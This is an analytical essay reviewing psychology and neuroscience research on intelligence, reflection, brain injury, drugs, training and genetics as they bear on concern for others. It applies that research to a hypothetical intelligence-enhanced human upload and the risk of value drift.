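High intelligence doesn't seem to go with a callous or manipulative character. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (manipulativeness). The correlation with intelligence was about 0.02 for narcissism and Machiavellianism and −0.08 for psychopathy. More intelligent people therefore tended to score slightly lower on psychopathy, but intelligence accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each trait.

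Even this weak relationship may have little to do with concern for others. It was clearest for the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy, and there was no relationship between intelligence and the side that involves superficial charm and manipulation. Intelligent psychopaths may be better at staying out of trouble without being any kinder.

Michels also obtained the original data from seven of the studies and analysed all 966 people together. This gave a correlation of −0.32, much stronger than in the main analysis. The difference may arise because many studies of psychopathy use groups of similar people, such as prisoners, which makes a relationship harder to see. But the stronger correlation could also be a quirk of these seven samples, and the main analysis drew on far more people.

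On this evidence, a company that chose a very intelligent person to scan would be no more likely to pick a manipulator than if it chose at random, and only slightly less likely to pick a psychopath. It would still have to screen for both traits. The studies can't show what would happen if engineers made a psychopath more intelligent, because they compare different people and don't follow anyone through such a change.

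### Ten seconds to think

The upload would also have far more time to think. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that thinking tends to make people more selfish. In daily life, people mostly deal with the same partners repeatedly, so many learn that cooperation benefits them and start to cooperate out of habit. They bring this habit into the laboratory, but if they stop to think, they notice that nobody there can reward or punish them, and some keep the money.

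If this is right, an upload's kindness might be a habit that she would eventually reason herself out of. In Rand's theory, people's intuitions can be generous or selfish, depending on their experience, but in a one-shot game deliberation can only push them towards selfishness.

Rand and his colleagues had groups of four play a single round of the public goods game, in which a selfish player contributes nothing. Some players had to decide within 10 seconds, and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. In the version with students in a laboratory, those who decided quickly gave more.

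In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated that version in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay, in percentage points of the money they had.

| Who is in the comparison | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
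| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

The choice of row matters because about two thirds of the people under time pressure in the replication took longer than 10 seconds. Suppose time pressure has no effect, and that a third of people naturally decide quickly and contribute 60%, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 45%. In the delayed group, where nearly everyone keeps to the rule, the average is 50%. If the researchers drop everyone in the time-pressure group who was too slow, only the quick deciders remain, averaging 60%. The groups then differ by 10 points, even though time pressure changed nobody's contribution.

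Rand (2017), in *Reflections on the Time-Pressure Cooperation Registered Replication Report*, defended excluding people who missed the deadline. His worry was reasonable, because a deadline that most people ignore is a weak test of the effect of hurrying. But in a later analysis of about 80 experiments, economists found no sign that effects were larger in experiments where more people followed the instructions.

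That analysis, from 2020, covered several ways of making people rely on intuition, such as distracting them with a memory task. On average, intuition raised cooperation by about 2 percentage points. Most of this came from six experiments in which researchers told people to trust their emotions over their reason. Without those six, the effect was 1 point, which the economists couldn't distinguish from zero. Telling people to follow their feelings may also hint at what the experimenter expects, so the six experiments aren't good evidence about intuition.

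*Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 60 experiments on altruism and found that promoting intuition had an overall effect close to zero. It made people more selfish in 57% of the experiments and more generous in 43%, but in 78% the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Rand's experiments therefore give little evidence that thinking would make an upload selfish, and the later analyses give no evidence that it would make her generous. All these experiments compare a hurried decision with a slightly less hurried one, whereas an upload could deliberate for a subjective century, which is about 300 million times as long as 10 seconds.

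### People who study ethics for a living

Ethics professors have spent years thinking about how to treat other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested whether this shows in their conduct. In 2014 they reported a survey of 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. It covered eight topics, including charity, voting, blood donation and keeping in touch with one's mother. They checked some of the answers against behaviour, for example by consulting voting records and sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students.

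The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any of the eight issues, though they had stricter opinions about some of them. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But nearly two fifths of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the researchers couldn't detect a difference between the groups. On charity, the link between what people said they ought to give and what they reported giving was weakest among the ethicists.

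An earlier study by Schwitzgebel, from 2009, is even less flattering to ethicists. He found that fairly obscure modern ethics books, which mostly specialists borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing from leading academic libraries than similar books on other areas of philosophy, though nobody knows who took them.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most matters, although the ethicists did report eating less meat. Studying ethics may therefore change conduct in some places and on some questions, though this result relies on self-reports.

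None of these studies randomly assigned people to become ethicists. People who find it hard to behave well might be drawn to the subject, in which case studying it could have improved them without making them better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation: most people aim to be about as good as the people around them. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is worse than she thought may then conclude that everyone is worse than she thought, and keep eating it. If Schwitzgebel is right, reflection would do little to improve the behavior of an upload who compared herself with ordinary people and found that she already behaved about as well as they did.

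### Arguments that changed what people did

Students seem easier to influence than professors. In a study published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read an article and attended one 50-minute discussion, and could also watch a video. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students.

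Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The students' opinions changed more than their purchases, with 43% of the group that studied meat agreeing that eating factory-farmed animals was unethical, compared with 29% of the other group. In a follow-up with different classes, the same researchers again found that meat purchases fell after students read and discussed the arguments.

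These results conflict with those for professors less than they seem to. The students had just heard a specific argument about something they did every day, whereas the professors may have made up their minds about meat decades earlier. Broader teaching may have less effect. A Swedish school reform that added civic education didn't make people more generous, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*.

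A student gives up very little by skipping a burger, so donations are a harder test. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey found that a moving story about a person in need increased donations, while abstract philosophical arguments had no detectable effect. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest to find an argument that would increase donations.

Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer won the contest with a short passage on trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds children and that a $25 donation can prevent. They wrote that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that a poor child's suffering must matter more than a thousandth as much as their own child's. Participants had a chance of winning $10 and could promise part of it to charity. Those who read the passage promised about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for those who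 read something unrelated.

The argument is meant to extend to strangers the concern people feel for those close to them. Parents could accept it without loving their children any less, and could still value their own child 999 times as much as someone else's. The argument also describes a child going blind, so emotion may explain part of its effect.

In a separate experiment published in 2020, Lindauer, Singer and others tested an argument that people have no good reason to favour nearby victims over distant ones, since that preference is only a product of evolution. The argument raised donations about as much as a photograph of a needy child did. People who received both didn't give significantly more than those who received only one.

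That last result affects how much we should expect a long reflection to change someone. If every new argument raised the dispatcher's giving by half, as the trachoma passage roughly did, seven arguments would raise it from 3% of her budget to 51%. But if persuasion levels off after the first appeal, she could read moral philosophy for a thousand years and still give about 5%. The experiments measured one decision about a small windfall, so they can't show which is more likely. She could also come across equally clever arguments for keeping her money, which these researchers had no reason to include.

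### Seven standard deviations

The Swedish study allows a rough estimate of how generous a much more intelligent person would be. Its highest band begins at an IQ of 126, less than two standard deviations above average, while tsvibt hopes to create people seven above. The table extrapolates the trend in charitable giving to that level in three ways, starting from the 17% of men who gave.

| How the trend continues | Share who would give to charity |
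|---|---|
| Add 7.1 percentage points per standard deviation, as in the whole population | 67% |
| Add 4.7 points, as within pairs of twins | 50% |
| Multiply by 1.41, as in the whole population | 192% |

The last figure is impossible, yet the rule that produces it fits the difference between average men and men one standard deviation above them just as well as the first rule. The trend has to change somewhere beyond the tested range, but the data can't show where, or whether it levels off or turns downwards.

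The cooperation experiments suggest how the link between intelligence and cooperation might reverse. High-scoring students kept cooperating because they understood that a cheated partner would stop cooperating. That threat disappears once an upload is like the strong player in the earlier example, who gained more from open conflict than from cooperation. A player with the high scorers' skill at working out what benefits her would then cheat, so intelligence and cooperation would go together only until other people could no longer hurt her. Every highly intelligent person researchers have studied could still be hurt by others.

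Intelligence might help people act on good intentions by reducing goal neglect. If it does, an upload should be better than the dispatcher at sticking to whatever she has decided to do. Some of the ethicists who ate meat despite disapproving of it may have been hungry and not thought about it, and as uploads they would have fewer such lapses. Others presumably knew what they thought of meat but wanted to eat it more than they wanted to avoid it, and greater intelligence would help them satisfy that desire.

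## What changing the brain does to concern for others

An upload's brain would change after the person's character had formed. Comparing more and less intelligent people can't show the effects of such a change. But injuries, diseases, drugs and training also change adults' brains, and researchers have measured the effects on guilt, generosity and trust.

### Losing guilt but not intelligence

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies low in the front of the brain, near the midline and above the eyes. Adults with damage to it often score normally on intelligence tests and can still explain the rules of good conduct, but they make bad decisions and have trouble getting along with other people.

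In *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) had six such patients play the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a *trust game*, in which one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. The patients gave less than healthy people did and were less trustworthy. They had normal expectations of what others would do, so they hadn't simply misunderstood how people behave.

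The researchers explained the results with a model in which people dislike unequal payoffs. In a simple version, someone who has *x* dollars when her partner has a smaller sum *y* values the outcome at

*x* − *β*(*x* − *y*),

where *β* measures her guilt about being ahead. Giving away a dollar costs her a dollar but narrows the gap by two, so she gives only if *β* is above one half. If an injury lowered her *β* from 0.6 to 0.4 (invented figures), she would go from splitting the money equally to keeping all of it. A moderate loss of guilt can therefore change what a person does completely.

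Six patients is a very small sample, but Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, tested 25 such patients, along with 15 people who had injuries elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest, or squeeze a handle hard to earn credits worth real money. On half the trials, the credits went to an anonymous stranger. The 25 patients earned about as much for themselves as the other two groups did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. The three groups had similar cognitive ability and similar levels of apathy.

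This is fairly good evidence that an injury can reduce concern for others without reducing self-interest. But while patients with damage near the midline helped less, those with damage slightly further to the side helped more than patients injured elsewhere. Engineers who altered this region without knowing exactly what each part did could make an upload either kinder or more selfish.

Brain damage can also make people look kind in a trust game without making them kinder. In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients handed over more money than healthy people did. Healthy people were more cautious with a human partner, who might betray them, than with a computer, but the patients took the same risks with both.

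### Injuries before the age of two

Adult patients had decades to learn how to behave before their injuries. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two people whose brains were damaged before they could learn this. A vehicle ran over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both grew up in stable middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally, and both had normal intelligence as adults.

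The woman stole from her family, lied constantly and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The man threatened people, sometimes attacked them, and neglected a child he had fathered. Neither showed any guilt. When the researchers asked them to reason about moral problems, they mostly considered how to avoid punishment, as a ten-year-old might. The adults the Iowa group had studied, who were injured later in life, could still reason about such problems in the laboratory and generally didn't steal or attack people.

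Later research at Iowa points the same way as these two cases, which could be unusual. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, people with early injuries made more self-serving moral judgments, and one of them thought it would be fine to harm an annoying boss.

The dispatcher is forty, so her upload would start with the rules she had already learned, as the adult patients did. A child whose brain engineers had altered before birth would start without any. Good parents might not make up for this, since the two patients' parents had spent a great deal of time and money trying to help them.

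Both patients scored normally on intelligence tests, but they planned badly, ignored the future consequences of their actions, and made childish attempts to hide their misdeeds. Their cases therefore have limited relevance to an upload who plans extremely well and feels no guilt, a combination that no observed injury has produced.

The injuries show that someone can score well on an intelligence test even when their concern for others is impaired, but not that raising intelligence would reduce that concern. Still, if engineers measured only reasoning after each change to the dispatcher's upload, they could take away her guilt and record the change as a success.

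### Gifts that cost nothing

Frontotemporal dementia gradually destroys the front and sides of the brain, often in late middle age. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that about half of patients behave in sociopathic ways while their memory stays relatively good. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* reports more criminal behaviour among patients with frontotemporal dementia than among those with Alzheimer's, in a Swedish sample of 220 patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed.

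Some of this is a loss of control rather than a loss of concern. According to *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, patients may understand what they are doing but be unable to stop themselves, and they sometimes admit that it was wrong.

Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017), in *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, tested generosity more directly. Patients and healthy people repeatedly chose between two cards that paid small sums to themselves and to the experimenter sitting next to them. Giving money to the experimenter reduced the participant's own winnings on some trials but not on others.

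| | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to give when it was free | 70% | 76% | 88% |
| Chose to give when it cost them money | 25% | 31% | 20% |

The frontotemporal patients gave less than the healthy participants when giving was free, and this was the only difference clearly greater than chance. The patients had lost some of their altruism in the weak sense, the kind that needs no sacrifice. Most of the good an enormously rich upload might do depends on this kind of altruism.

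This result is less clear than the results from brain injuries, because these patients also had problems with memory, planning and arithmetic. The Alzheimer's patients had similar problems, and the amount they gave when giving was free fell between those of the other two groups. General confusion may therefore explain part of the drop. Healthy people also gave so little when giving cost them money that the disease could hardly have lowered the amount much further.

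### Serotonin and harm

Drugs change the brain more gently than injuries do, and the changes usually wear off. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and colleagues compared the effects of citalopram, a placebo and another drug on healthy volunteers. Citalopram is a common antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain.

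Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to say it was wrong to kill one person to save five, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer costs the other player money. Crockett and her colleagues concluded that serotonin makes people more averse to harming others. The effects were larger in people who were more empathetic to begin with, so the drug seems to have strengthened an existing motive.

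A stronger aversion to harm would raise *c*, the strength of the dispatcher's conscience. But as an upload, she would do most of her harm at a distance, by taking land or diverting electricity, rather than in person, as in pushing someone off a bridge. The drug made no difference to judgments about harms with little emotional force.

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment in which volunteers could earn money by agreeing to painful electric shocks, given either to themselves or to a stranger. Most people want more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to inflict either kind of shock. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced their extra reluctance to hurt the stranger. Adjusting an upload's dopamine to make her more motivated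 or quicker to learn might therefore also affect how she treated people.

### The rise and fall of oxytocin

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues made it famous with *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005). In their experiment, 58 people played a trust game after taking either oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray. Thirteen of the 29 on oxytocin handed over all their money, compared with six of the 29 on the placebo. People began to hope that a spray could make humanity more cooperative.

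By 2015 six other studies had failed to find the effect, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the original experiment, then helped run a large replication, which in 2020 found no general effect on trust. Kroll and colleagues tested another 211 people and combined their results with the 2020 data. Among all 532 people, any effect was too small to interest most laboratories, and it didn't depend on how trusting people were at the start.

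In August 2026 Vogt, Bengart, Fehr and others revived a narrower claim in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They tested 359 unusually distrustful men and found that oxytocin raised their trust by roughly 15%. They had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't have picked this group after seeing the results. The result is hard to reconcile with Kroll's finding about initial trust, but a modest effect in distrustful men now seems more likely than not.

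Even so, trust isn't altruism, since a player who hands over money may expect to get more back. In a University of Zurich announcement, Fehr suggests that oxytocin may make people expect more cooperation or worry less about being cheated. The second effect wouldn't apply to an upload whom nobody could cheat, because the upload would have no such worry.

Research on oxytocin and giving is at an earlier stage than research on oxytocin and trust. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment in which the hormone increased donations from people with harder childhoods. Given the trouble replicating oxytocin's effect on trust, it would be sensible to wait for a replication of this result.

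Electrical stimulation of the brain made people slightly more generous in one study. In *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (Hu, Moisa and Ruff, 2026), researchers passed weak alternating currents through participants' scalps to synchronise activity in two brain regions while they divided money. Participants chose the more generous option 16% of the time, compared with 15% under sham stimulation and 14% under a current of a different frequency. The current worked mainly when participants had less money than their partners, and the upload would never have less than others.

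### Nine months of practice

Training changes the brain through ordinary learning, so it may be a better model for reflection than a drug. The largest experiment of this kind is the ReSource project, which the neuroscientist Tania Singer led in Germany. Adults practised daily for up to nine months, in three-month blocks. One block trained attention to the present moment, another care and compassion, and a third the ability to understand others' points of view. A comparison group took the same tests without training.

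Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that only the compassion block increased altruistic behaviour, which they measured with tasks such as giving money to strangers and charities. Learning to understand other people's thoughts did not increase it. So an upload made more intelligent could become very good at working out what people think and feel without caring any more about them.

After all three blocks, participants described themselves as kinder and more helpful, but these descriptions didn't match how their behavior had changed. An upload who reported that long reflection had improved her character might be just as mistaken.

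The other blocks are a useful check on the compassion result because they took as much time and also involved teachers and fellow students. But someone who spends three months practising compassion can easily guess what the researchers hope to see. The participants had also volunteered for a long course of mental training, so they presumably wanted to change. It isn't clear that the exercises would work on someone who didn't want to, or that the effects would last for years after the practice stopped.

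### Genes for intelligence and genes for giving

Embryo selection would change the brain before the person had any character to preserve. Whether selecting embryos for intelligence would also change how generous people are depends on whether some of the same genes influence both.

Twins provide evidence that genes matter. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the share of variation that comes from genes. For example, correlations of 0.3 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins would give a share of 20%. (These correlations are invented.)

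In 2009, David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins make decisions about giving money away, and estimated that genes explained about a fifth of the differences between people. Genes may explain more of the differences in people's lasting tendency to give, because a single decision also reflects mood and chance. Either figure would describe differences between people in present-day Sweden, not how much of any one person's generosity is fixed at birth.

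How far selection for intelligence would shift giving depends on the *genetic correlation*, the extent to which variants that raise one trait also raise the other. A standard formula gives the expected shift in giving, in standard deviations, as

*d* × *r* × *h*,

where *d* is the gain in intelligence in units of its genetic standard deviation, *r* is the genetic correlation and *h* is the square root of the heritability of giving. If genes explain half of the variation in intelligence, *d* is about 0.7 for the 7 IQ points that Nucleus Genomics advertises, and about 10 for the 105 points that tsvibt hopes for. With a heritability of 20%, *h* is about 0.45.

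Suppose that *r* is −0.2, so that variants for intelligence make people slightly less generous. The children of parents who gained 7 points would on average be 0.06 standard deviations less generous, which nobody would notice. With a gain of 105 points, the shift would be about 0.9 standard deviations, and the average child would be less generous than about four fifths of people today. If *r* were 0.2, the shift would be equally large but towards generosity. A correlation too weak to matter in ordinary families could therefore matter a great deal at the extremes. The Swedish records of charitable giving give some reason to expect a positive *r*. The formula may also fail for a gain of 105 points, which is far outside the range in which people have tested it.

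### Making people better on purpose

Engineers might also alter concern for others deliberately. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that people ought to pursue *moral enhancement*, which means using technology to improve moral dispositions. They argue that technology is making it easier for a few people to destroy everyone, while people cooperate poorly across large and diverse populations. The philosopher Tom Douglas makes the more modest claim that it is permissible for people to improve their own motives, since this doesn't put anyone else at a disadvantage.

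The bioethicist John Harris is sceptical. *NORMAL HUMAN VARIATION* recounts that he and Sarah Chan think education, example and moral reasoning are still the most reliable ways to improve people. Harris has often criticised the citalopram result. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five is more averse to causing harm, but not everybody would agree that she is morally better.

In *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity*, the political scientist Ahlskog (2017) worries about a different side effect, that people who come to care more about one group will have less time and money left for another. MDMA, for instance, appears to increase people's empathy with friends but not with strangers. Ahlskog therefore proposes reducing self-interest instead.

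In his model, someone divides a total *G* between herself, the people close to her and everyone else. If she gives them *g*ₛ, *g*ₙ and *g*ᵥ, her satisfaction is

*s*√*g*ₛ + *n*√*g*ₙ + *w*√*g*ᵥ,

where *s*, *n* and *w* are the strengths of her self-interest, her partial concern and her concern for strangers. She does best by dividing *G* in proportion to the squares of these strengths. The dispatcher's budget of $40,000, $18,000 and $2,000 fits the model if the squares are 20, 9 and 1. The table shows how her spending would change, with rounded figures.

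| Change to her motives | Herself | Her children | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Concern for her children doubles | $21,100 | $37,900 | $1,100 |
| Concern for strangers doubles | $36,400 | $16,400 | $7,300 |
| Self-interest halves | $20,000 | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| Self-interest disappears | $0 | $54,000 | $6,000 |

Reducing her self-interest is the only change that leaves both her children and strangers better off, which is what Ahlskog requires of a moral enhancement. But strangers gain more if her concern for them doubles than if her self-interest disappears. His proposal would therefore help people whose lives depend on an upload who doesn't know them, but less than doubling the upload's concern for strangers would.

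Ahlskog also recommends cognitive enhancement, because a more capable person has more time and energy to spend on everyone. In the model, a tenfold increase in *G* gives strangers ten times as much, though their share stays at 3% of the total. He warns that this doesn't apply to psychopaths or people who want to hurt others, who would do more damage. The model omits any harm that a person's selfish spending does to others.

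The evidence that anyone can reduce self-interest safely is thin. Ahlskog suggests reducing it by weakening the sense of being separate from the rest of the world, and cites research on awe, meditation and psychedelic drugs. In two experiments, people who had practised mindfulness for a few weeks were more likely to give up their chair to someone in need. He accepts that something other than a weaker sense of self may explain the result. Reducing self-interest too far could also make a person sacrifice herself, and he does not settle whether that would be ethical.

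Other critics think that moral enhancement targets individuals when the problems are political, or that kinder people would be easier to dominate. *Moral Enhancement* uses a computer simulation to explore what a population might do if its members could choose their social motives. A hundred agents played games with one another, then adjusted their motives to resemble those of agents who seemed successful.

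The population usually settled into one of two states. In one, everybody wanted good results for themselves and others. In the other, everybody wanted bad results for themselves and others, and was satisfied because they got them. When the researchers replaced the poorest 5% of agents after each round, the second state almost always collapsed. An upload with limitless wealth would never be poor enough to be replaced this way.

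In a further version, a selfish agent looked ahead before deciding whether to change its motives. It did better by its own selfish standards if it came to care about others, because this made mutually beneficial results more likely. That gives a selfish person a reason to choose a kinder character, but only if she still needs other people's cooperation.

### From small changes to a redesign

Concern for others seems fairly robust to small changes in the brain. A dose of citalopram or a weak electric current shifts people's choices only modestly. Even Lockwood's patients, who had serious brain injuries, earned the stranger about three quarters as much as healthy people did. But Anderson's two patients had behaved terribly for years, so a result like Lockwood's isn't enough to show that a person is safe to live with, let alone to obey.

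Lasting changes to the brain are more dangerous than a drug's temporary effects because they may remove the motive for reversing them. Someone who dislikes what a drug does to her can usually stop taking it. She remembers what she was like before, and her friends can tell her if she has become unkind. But Anderson's first patient blamed other people for her misdeeds and denied that anything was wrong with her. An upload who had lost her guilt might also see nothing to repair, so somebody else would need the power to restore her.

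Small changes can also add up to value drift. If engineers made 300 improvements to the upload's reasoning, and each one reduced her *c* by 1%, only about 5% of it would be left. Vogt and colleagues used 359 men to measure a change of about 15%, so a change of 1% would be almost impossible to detect in ordinary experiments. With an upload, engineers could instead run thousands of identical copies with and without each change and compare what they did. This would work only for situations the engineers could stage convincingly, and she would be harder to fool as she became more intelligent.

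A redesign would go beyond anything in these studies. Injuries remove tissue, and drugs adjust the signals between cells that evolved to work together. Rebuilding the cortex would change the thoughts that reach the older circuits underneath. If Byrnes is right that those circuits produce sympathy in response to certain patterns of thought about other people, an upload with those circuits intact could still feel nothing for anyone, because her new cortex no longer produced those patterns.
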